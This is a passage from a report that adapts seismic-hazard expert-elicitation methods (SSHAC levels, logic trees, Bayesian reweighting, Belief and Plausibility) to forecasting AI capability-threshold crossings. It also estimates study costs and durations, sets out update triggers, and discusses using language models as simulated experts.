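The problem mostly disappears when the branches are ranges of a measurable quantity, like the doubling times in the worked example, because exactly one range contains the true value. It is much harder to avoid when the branches are rival theories.

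MacGillivray calls the result conditional on current knowledge. A company can't judge from that how far off the forecast might be, but the team can estimate it. Suppose the team gives a 10% chance that none of the six paths in the worked example is even roughly right. The six paths then contribute 0.9 × 19.6%, or about 18%, to the chance of a crossing within 12 months. If all six are wrong, the right model is unknown, and this possibility could add anything from zero to 10 percentage points. The chance of a crossing is therefore between 18% and 28%. If the team gives a 30% chance that all six are wrong, the range is 14% to 44%. An ordinary logic tree would report 20% in both cases.

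Evaluators may also disagree about whether to build caution into the weights. Some philosophers think risk assessors should consider social values when they choose between models. MacGillivray would keep such values out of the assessment and apply them when the decision is made. This seems right for AI thresholds. If worried evaluators raise the weight of the fastest branch and the company then adds its own safety margin, the company unknowingly counts the same caution twice.

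### The "no one's model" problem

Under the 1997 guidelines, experts can accept a combined distribution as a fair summary without agreeing with it. Zanetti and colleagues point out that the final model may therefore be one that no expert believes. In the worked example the mean is 20%, but no single path gives that figure.

Zanetti and colleagues worry that combining many models weakens people's sense of responsibility. A modeler may take less care if their model will be only one of many. The integrator may include every available model to show the full range of opinion, without vouching for any of them. The 1997 guidelines make the integrator responsible for the whole study, but Zanetti and colleagues argue that this covers only whether the combination is fair, so nobody is responsible for whether the hazard estimate is correct. They compare this to the "problem of many hands" in engineering,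 where so many people contribute to a project that nobody can tell who could have prevented a failure.

The NRC's later rules on intellectual ownership and implausible models answer much of this objection for Level 3 studies. It applies better to Level 4 studies, where each expert or small team builds a separate logic tree.

Mulargia and colleagues argue that PSHA protects everyone involved from responsibility for acting on the result, because the seismologist supplies best estimates, the engineer uses them, and the owner can later show that the plant followed an accepted method. They want owners and officials to take responsibility for the uncertainty themselves.

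An AI company could use a SSHAC study to avoid blame in the same way, by saying after a disaster that independent experts had given only an 8% chance of a crossing. To prevent this, the sponsors could publish in advance what each of them will do at forecast probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25%, and name the executive who will decide. That executive would then be accountable for the response, while the integration team would be accountable for the forecast.

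### How AI differs from earthquakes

A hazard map has almost no effect on when the next earthquake strikes, but AI progress depends on investment and law, and investors and lawmakers can respond to a forecast. Suppose the chance of a crossing within a year is 40% if nobody reacts. Suppose also that after a forecast of p is published, there is a probability p that the government will pass a law that halves that chance. The true chance is then 0.4 − 0.2p. If the team publishes 40%, the true chance falls to 32%, so the forecast is too high because the government may act on it. Only a forecast of about 33% would match the true chance after publication. A forecast could also raise the chance if an early date attracted investors.

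Separate forecasts with and without the law would show the assumptions, but the team would still have to predict how governments will behave. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models are static, and that standard Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects, can't contain feedback loops. A logic tree has the same limitation unless the team builds the feedback into the calculation on each path.

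AI also lacks a long record of events. The Italian catalog contains 19 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more and thousands of smaller ones. AI companies have announced only a few threshold crossings, under definitions that keep changing. Jackson and colleagues note that a model of catastrophe can't be validated without comparing it with outcomes, but its purpose is to help prevent those outcomes. They suggest testing one part of the model at a time, for example by comparing an estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers with the results of a controlled trial.

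Capability forecasts are easier to check than catastrophe forecasts, because a company that detects a threshold crossing early can record the date and still prevent the harm. Forecasters could eventually build up a catalog of crossings without any disasters.

Much of the best evidence is secret. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to outsiders and less sensitive than its exact numbers. A SSHAC team could therefore publish every branch of its tree even if a few weights depended on private tests. The experts also wanted a neutral body to collect information, like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies hesitated to share data with regulators. Neither idea would fully correct for selective reporting. If a company gives the team only its successful tests, the tree will be biased even if the team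 publishes all of it.

The most important model may be one that nobody has thought of. Seismologists are unsure how faults release strain, but they have an established theory of plate tectonics. AI researchers have no comparable theory that limits how much a new training method could achieve. Jackson and colleagues warn that many methods for assessing AI risk may give only a lower bound, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. If a team finds three independent routes to a capability, each with a 10% chance of success this year, it will estimate a 27% chance that at least one succeeds. If it has missed a fourth such route, the chance is 34%. The team can reserve some weight for the unknown, but it can't determine from the evidence how much to reserve.

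### What AI forecasters can check within months

New AI models arrive frequently, which is a large advantage because a team can soon see which of its branches predicted them well. In the method Zanetti and colleagues describe for using such evidence, the analyst multiplies each branch's weight by the probability the branch assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights so they add to one.

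In the worked example, the best AI model has a time horizon of 20 hours. Suppose the best horizon six months later is 45 hours, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon after six months | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 hours | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 5 months | 46 hours | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 8 months | 34 hours | 0.20 | 0.19 |

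One measurement has nearly eliminated the fastest branch. But it doesn't help determine whether the dangerous capability will appear at 160 hours or 1,280, a question that mattered almost as much to the forecast. AI forecasters who learn from ordinary test scores, like seismologists who learn from small earthquakes, still have to assume that the results apply to the event they care about.

The team can also check whether its ranges are wide enough. If it makes 80 forecasts a year with 90% ranges, about 8 results should fall outside them. If the ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, about 24 will. That difference would be obvious if the forecasts were independent, but with a correlation of 0.2 between misses, 80 forecasts give only about as much information as five independent ones, so the team would need several years of results.

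Such checks could also test the SSHAC process itself. MacGillivray suggests that comparing forecasts with outcomes could in principle show which ways of running an expert study work best. In AI, a SSHAC team, a Delphi panel and an analyst with a simple trend line could all forecast the same quantities. If the SSHAC team's forecasts were better, that would be direct evidence for a process that people otherwise have to trust. If they were no better after several rounds, the long workshops would be hard to justify for that kind of question.

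### Ranking ranges by confidence

Some critics would keep the models but stop giving them precise weights. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, adapts an approach by the philosophers Brian Hill and Richard Bradley. Under this approach, experts see the data and every model's estimate, then judge the final quantity directly. They may have low confidence in a narrow range, medium confidence in a wider one and high confidence in a still wider one. These confidence levels are ranked without being assigned numerical values. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly distinguish confidence in a finding from the likelihood of an event.

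Zanetti illustrates the idea with Italy's new seismic hazard model, which combines eleven models of earthquake rates. Their estimates for magnitude 4.5 earthquakes range from about 3 to 17 a year, with a weighted average of 5.7. The two models that experts rated highest give about 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti argues that experts who are equally confident in these two should report a separate range around each estimate, since they would not believe a value of 5.4, which lies between them.

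This is an illustration, not a test, because Zanetti assumed how confident the experts were instead of asking them. If the experts' weights add up to one, the two models together receive only about 44% of the total. A real panel might not have produced two clear peaks.

For AI, such a report could show that experts are split between a crossing next year and one in the 2030s, with little support for the years between. A full logic tree would also contain this information, but readers who saw only its mean date would miss the split.

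The approach also connects confidence to the stakes. Suppose the evaluators in the worked example have low confidence that the chance of a crossing within 12 months is about 20%. They have medium confidence that it is between 9% and 23%, and high confidence only that it is between 1% and 83%. The company can spend $50 million on a precaution that takes effect immediately and prevents a $200 million loss. At 20%, the expected loss is about $39 million, so the precaution isn't worth the money.

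If the company regards the stakes as high, it may insist on the range that the evaluators hold with high confidence. One cautious rule that Zanetti mentions then compares the worst expected result of each option. Without the precaution, the worst expected loss is $166 million, based on a chance of 83%. The precaution costs $50 million, so under this rule the company should take it.

The reversal depends entirely on one extreme value, so a single extreme opinion can determine the decision, whereas in a logic tree it can distort the mean. Somebody also has to decide which stakes count as high. A team could reduce the influence of extreme opinions by asking the evaluators to justify the ends of each range as carefully as the middle. Zanetti says the two approaches are compatible, so the team could build its logic tree first and ask about confidence afterwards.

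### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to separate evidence from ignorance about AI catastrophe. The method could also apply to a threshold crossing. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees only one star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of visible sides that have a star.

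Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief, which measures the evidence for the event, is C. Plausibility, which is one minus the evidence against it, is C + I. The corresponding probability is C / (C + N), which doesn't depend on I.

An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might therefore think the matter is well understood (C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance) or have hardly any evidence either way (C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and almost complete ignorance). A logic tree that uses only the expert's probability would represent both cases identically.

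Lohn applies this to a study in which one group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another put it at 25%. Mathematically, both groups could have seen equally strong evidence for a catastrophe, while the skeptics saw far more evidence against it. A workshop leader would want to know if this was the case, because the debate should then focus on the evidence against a catastrophe.

Combining experts' judgments is more difficult. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, the combined figure depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which mathematical rule the analyst uses.

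| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts don't know | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| The experts are certain it won't happen | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The experts are certain it won't happen | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the contradictions between the experts' certainties have a total weight of 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Yager's rule assigns this weight to ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and rescales the remaining weights.

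Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which AI forecasters often lack. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging. In one of his examples, this method gives a Belief of 5.2%, while Dempster's rule gives 7.8%.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results, and that people have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities. He mainly aims to improve communication rather than accuracy. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for an event and how strong it is against it. A SSHAC team could easily put these two questions to every proponent.

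The earlier calculation for an unknown model fits this scheme. In the worked example, 10% ignorance gives a Belief of 18% and a Plausibility of 28%, while 50% ignorance gives 10% and 60%. The probability is 20% in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the difference. The fractiles of the logic tree don't either, because they show only how much the listed models disagree. A company whose precaution is worth buying if the probability is at least 25% would learn from the Belief and Plausibility that the unknown model could change its decision. It might then be worth paying for more evidence or choosing a precaution that is easy to reverse.

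A range from 10% to 60% is harder to score than a single probability, though. Forecasters could protect themselves by always claiming to be very uncertain, because later results would rarely count against them. An AI team should therefore also publish the single probability of 20%, so that others can score it with the team's other forecasts.

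## Cost, duration and keeping the forecast current

The earthquake hazard at a nuclear plant barely changes while a team studies it, so the team can take several years. AI changes so quickly that a forecast could be out of date before the reviewers write their closing letter. An AI team therefore needs a faster study than seismologists usually run, and a cheap way to update the forecast.

### Time, staff and money

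Reliable budgets for seismic hazard studies are hard to find. This includes PEGASOS and its refinement, as well as the studies for the central and eastern United States, Hanford, Diablo Canyon and Idaho. The NRC compares the costs of the four levels only in words, from "lowest" at Level 1 to "significantly greater" at Level 3.

Durations are easier to find. Hanks and colleagues give them for the early studies. *An Application of the SSHAC Level 3 Process* (Coppersmith, Bommer and colleagues, 2013) gives the schedule for Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington State. Idaho National Laboratory's *Work Plan for the Site-wide SSHAC Level 3 Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2019) gives one for a government research site. *A streamlined approach for the seismic hazard assessment* (Aldama-Bustos, Tromans and colleagues) describes a shorter study for Hinkley Point, a new British nuclear plant.

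| Study | Level | Duration | Staff or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, earthquakes | 4 | 4 years | Six teams of three and seven individual experts |
| Yucca Mountain, volcanoes | 4 | 3 years | Ten experts |
| PEGASOS | 4 | 4 years | Four teams of three and nine individual experts |
| PEGASOS refinement | 4 | Just over 5 years | Four source teams and separate ground-motion experts |
| Eastern North America | 3 | 4 years | Ground motion only, with an integration team of three |
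| Central and eastern United States | 3 | Planned for 2 years from September 2008, finished in 2011 | Earthquake sources only, with a team of about 15 |
| Hanford | 3 | 28 months (planned) | Five locations, two sponsors |
| Idaho | 3 | 33 months (planned) | Two integration teams of seven |
| Hinkley Point | Enhanced 2 | 21 months | Eleven outside experts and two reviewers |

The Hanford figure does not include more than two years of earlier planning. The 1988 study of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, came before the guidelines but resembled a Level 3 study, with several workshops, field trips and extensive peer review.

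Some of these durations include fieldwork as well as expert work. Idaho's schedule included almost a year of new data collection, with laser mapping of the nearest faults, alongside the first workshops. An update of the Yucca Mountain volcano study took four years, including a one-year pause for drilling. The original earthquake study there could draw on 15 years of earlier geological research. A SSHAC study's budget can therefore look small because it excludes the cost of existing data.

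In AI, the closest equivalent to drilling is timing people on long tasks. In January 2026, METR lacked measured human times for 26 long tasks. If three people each spent 16 hours on every one of these, the work would take 1,248 hours, or 156 person-days, even if everyone succeeded. A sponsor should budget for this separately from the forecast, because the measurements would be useful to other researchers too.

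### Why Level 3 costs so much more than Level 2

If two members of a Level 2 team spend a day with each of 12 outside experts, the conversations take 36 person-days, including the experts' time. At Level 3, three four-day workshops with 35 people take 420 person-days, not counting preparation and travel.

Workshops also slow a study down, because the organizers have to find weeks when everybody is free. Idaho's plan has about 40 days of meetings spread over 33 months, and more than 50 subcontracts to negotiate and manage. Aldama-Bustos and colleagues put the typical duration at 6 to 12 months for Level 2 and at least 30 months for Level 3. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 adds much less, mainly separate meetings with each expert or small team.

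The NRC lists considerations for choosing a level, such as the facility's danger, the technical uncertainty, public concern, and the time and money available, but it gives no formula. An ordinary building would usually justify a low level, and a new nuclear plant in complicated geology a high one. Forecasting AI thresholds looks much like the NRC's example of a hard case, which is a nuclear plant in a country with little regulation, where the public is watching closely, the science is very uncertain and there is hardly any time.

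Level 3's main advantage is that a regulator is more likely to trust the result. The comparison of thirty hazard studies found that the level made little difference to the amount of uncertainty, and nobody has shown that higher levels are more accurate. Choosing a lower level for a dangerous facility may still save less than it seems to, because the NRC expects the regulator's review to take longer. The added trust could be worth the extra cost if several companies and a government agree to act on one forecast. A company that only needs to schedule its own security work could reasonably choose Level 2.

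Hanks and colleagues recommend that the sponsor choose the study level with the regulator. Before paying for a study, AI companies could similarly discuss the level with the agency they hope to convince.

### Cheaper designs

The Hinkley Point team wanted nearly the assurance of a Level 3 study at a cost closer to that of Level 2. It interviewed its outside experts individually, often more than once, and had each approve a written summary. It relied heavily on video calls and combined its working meetings with its workshops.

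The study won regulatory approval at what Aldama-Bustos and colleagues call "considerably lower cost" than Level 3, though they give no figure. The team still documented and checked its work thoroughly. It wrote 19 technical reports, and two groups calculated the hazard with different software. Their results usually differed by less than 1%, and never by more than 5%.

Another team might not save as much, because Hinkley Point already had hazard studies and ground investigations. Some outside experts advised both the team and its reviewers, and Aldama-Bustos and colleagues concede that it would have been better to use different people for each. The design also gives up direct debate between experts. In AI that could be a serious loss, as in the malware pilot, where neither group had to answer the other. An inexpensive remedy would be to send each expert the best opposing argument and ask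 for a written reply.

Sponsors can also save money by sharing the expensive part of the work. In 2012 Coppersmith and Bommer proposed running one regional study at Level 3 or 4 and then adapting it to each site at Level 2. The study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States serves many plants in this way. According to *Proposed Risk-Informed Seismic Hazard Periodic Reevaluation Methodology* (Kammerer, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2016), the adapted study still counts as Level 3 if it adds local information and leaves the regional model unchanged. At Hanford, two sponsors instead shared the cost of a single study. It met the requirements of both the Department of Energy and the NRC, according to the final report, *Hanford Site-Wide Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Coppersmith, Bommer and colleagues, 2014).

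AI companies could jointly pay for a Level 3 model of general AI progress. Each company would then add its own computing power, private test results and threshold at Level 2. If one company's private results showed growth outside the range allowed by the shared model, the shared team would have to reconsider its model, because adjusting that company's Level 2 study would not be enough.

Hanks and colleagues also suggest ways to shorten Level 4 studies, which have tended to alternate between bursts of activity and long gaps in which people forget what they learned. They would fix all the dates before the study begins, with shorter intervals between workshops, and have the experts commit to the schedule. They would build the database and do any essential scientific analysis before the formal process starts. To save time, they advise against documenting the experts' interim judgments.

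### An estimate for an AI study

This estimate is a proposal, and every number in it is an assumption. The Level 3 study has ten evaluators, split between a team for test scores and a team for what the scores mean in practice. They meet for 27 days, compared with about 40 in Idaho's plan. The Level 2 study has four evaluators.

| Work, in person-days | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' meetings | 4 × 10 = 40 | 10 × 27 = 270 |
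| Evaluators' reading, modeling and writing | 4 × 40 = 160 | 10 × 60 = 600 |
| Outside experts | 12 × 1 = 12 | 24 × 5 = 120 |
| Reviewers | 3 × 12 = 36 | 5 × 27 = 135 |
| Manager, analyst and database manager | 3 × 30 = 90 | 3 × 130 = 390 |
| Total | 338 | 1,515 |

Lorenz and Fritz note that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour and eight hours a day, Level 2 would cost about $0.8 million and Level 3 about $3.6 million, excluding travel and new tests. The least certain estimate is the time evaluators spend working between meetings. Doubling it would raise the total to 498 person-days for Level 2 and 2,115 for Level 3.

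Five separate Level 3 studies, one for each company, would take 7,575 person-days in total, while one shared Level 3 study with five Level 2 adaptations would take 3,205.

These sums are small compared with the losses in the worked example. A $3.6 million study would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $200 million loss from being unprepared by 1.8 percentage points. The time a study takes is a bigger obstacle than its price.

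### A slow study of a fast subject

A 30-month Level 3 study that began in mid-2024 would finish around the end of 2026. Its team would have started work before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. If the time horizon doubles every five months, it grows 64-fold in 30 months.

The worked example shows how often the forecast would arrive too late.

| Length of study | Mean chance of a crossing before it ends |
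|---|---|
| 9 months (typical Level 2) | 9% |
| 21 months (Hinkley Point) | 53% |
| 30 months (shortest typical Level 3) | 75% |

If the company delayed its 12-month security work until a Level 2 forecast was ready, the chance of finishing too late would rise from 20% to 53%. The delay would add about $67 million to the expected loss, more than 80 times the estimated price of the study. The company should start the work now and use the forecast to decide whether to speed it up, slow it down or add to it.

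An AI team could probably finish a Level 3 study much faster than a seismic team. Idaho's plan allows over three months for the preliminary hazard calculations and four and a half for the final ones, while an AI logic tree like the one in the worked example can be calculated in seconds. If the database were ready in advance, the team could hold the workshops in the second, third and fifth months and publish the final report in the eighth. Each evaluator would have to work about half time to fit in the estimated 87 days.

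No SSHAC team has shown that Level 3 works at this speed. Hanks and colleagues think that holding the workshops closer together need not make a study worse if it keeps all the essential steps. But in the Swiss refinement project, delays left less time for evaluating the models. A safer plan would be to publish a Level 2 forecast first and then continue to Level 3 with the same database. If the Level 3 study ran late, the companies would still have the Level 2 forecast to use.

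### When to update a forecast

The NRC treats a finished study as a snapshot of what people knew at the time. The Department of Energy requires its nuclear sites to review their hazard studies at least every ten years. Hanford's new study began after one of these reviews concluded that the site's 1996 study was no longer adequate, because newer data, models and methods might change the hazard estimate.

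The NRC recommends starting a review with a small Level 1 study that uses the latest information. Reviewers then compare it with the old study to check whether the evidence, the model's inputs, the mean hazard or the reasons behind the model have changed. They also compare the new hazard with what the plant can withstand and with its safety goals. A change in the reasons can matter even if the hazard stays the same, because an old argument may no longer be defensible.

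Kammerer and colleagues propose a similar check at Level 1 or 2, with peer review throughout. They stress that this smaller study only tests whether an update is necessary and that engineers shouldn't use it for design. The NRC gives no numerical rule for how large a change must be to require an update.

The right-hand column of this table is a proposal.

| Decision | Seismic rule | Trigger in AI |
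|---|---|---|
| Replace | Run a new study at Level 3 or 4 if much of the old one is no longer defensible | A new training method makes several of the tree's models indefensible |
| Revise | Change the affected parts at Level 2 or 3 | METR changes its tasks, and the measured doubling time moves outside the team's range |
| Refine | Add local information to a regional study at Level 2 or 3 | A company applies the shared forecast to its own threshold |
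| Correct | Fix a nontechnical error and document the change | The report gives the wrong release date for an AI model in a table |
| Keep | Continue to use the study if it still captures the center, body and range | New results fit the forecast, and no important argument has changed |

Ten years between reviews would be far too long for AI. A time horizon that doubles every five months grows by about half in three, so a check every quarter seems reasonable. Each check would take 26 person-days, with two analysts working ten days each and two reviewers working three days each, for a total of 104 person-days a year.

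The team should check the forecast immediately if a new model of AI progress appears that no branch covers, or if a result moves the forecast past a probability at which a sponsor has promised to act. It should also do so if a developer changes the threshold, in which case the team would have to decide whether the old question is still worth forecasting.

A single surprising test score should not be enough to trigger an update to the forecast. If the team makes 20 forecasts a quarter with 90% ranges, at least one result will fall outside its range in 88% of quarters, even if the team is perfectly calibrated and the results are independent. Five or more will do so in only about 4% of quarters, so five would be a better trigger. AI results often move together, which would raise the rate of false alarms above 4%.

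### Twelve months without a crossing

Some updates need no new workshop, because the arithmetic follows from the original tree. Suppose that 12 months pass in the worked example and AI has not crossed the threshold. The analyst can reweight the paths in the same way as after a new measurement, using Bayes' rule:

wᵢ′ = wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ wⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the old weight of path i, pᵢ is its probability of a crossing within the first 12 months, and wᵢ′ is its new weight. The sum in the denominator is 0.804, the original forecast's probability of no crossing.

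| Central date (months) | Old weight | Chance of no crossing by month 12 | New weight | Chance of a crossing in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.311 | 23% |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.990 | 0.123 | 49% |
| 18 | 0.15 | 0.912 | 0.170 | 81% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.772 | 0.240 | 92% |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.169 | 0.032 | Over 99% |

The weight on the fastest path falls from 0.15 to about 0.03, and the weight on the nearer threshold, 3 doublings away, falls from 0.50 to 0.39. A new measurement of the time horizon would not have changed the threshold's weight.

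The mean chance of a crossing in the next 12 months rises from 20% to 52%, though a reader might expect it to fall. It rises because AI is a year closer to the threshold, and on most paths the central date is now near. If the analyst updated the weights but forgot to account for the year that has passed, the forecast would fall to 10% instead, and a company that relied on that number could make a dangerous mistake.

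The calculation also assumes that evaluators would have noticed a crossing. If they would detect only 80% of first-year crossings, the fastest path keeps a weight of about 0.06, twice as much as before, and AI may already have crossed the threshold undetected.

The team could put the reweighting rule in its original plan, so that reviewers approve it before anyone knows which way it will move the forecast. But Bayes' rule only redistributes weight among the existing branches, so at each quarterly check the team also has to look for models that no branch represents.

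### Simulated experts

Language models could make some of this work cheaper. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study with people usually takes three to four months. They also mention a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants that involved several hundred experts over several years. Forecasters can rerun a panel of simulated experts whenever the evidence changes, without its earlier answers carrying over.

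Lorenz and Fritz tried this with the ice-sheet study. When they added observations published after the original study, GPT-5.1's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that such a panel responds to new evidence, but not that its new estimates are more accurate.

Two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, predicted hacking scores about as well as the leading commercial models in the experiment. An AI team could run such models on its own computers, which would help protect confidential test results. Using models from several developers would also be sensible, because training might have biased a company's own model in favor of that company's progress.

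Outside experts account for only 8% of the person-days in the Level 3 estimate (120 of 1,515) and 4% at Level 2. Replacing all of them would save little and would remove the people who know the evidence best. Most of the cost is the evaluators' time, and a SSHAC study needs evaluators who can answer for its result. AI tools might save more if they help the evaluators by summarizing papers and checking calculations. If these tools halved the evaluators' work between meetings, Level 3 would need 300 fewer person-days, a saving of about 20%.

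Simulated experts are also weakest at distant extrapolation, and their stated ranges are too narrow. They seem better suited to signaling a need for review between studies than to setting branch weights. Each month, the team could give several language models the same new evidence and look for large changes in their answers. Lorenz and Fritz found that disagreement between underlying models and the spread of answers before discussion were better signs of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel. If most models' answers moved sharply in the same direction, the human evaluators could begin their next check early.
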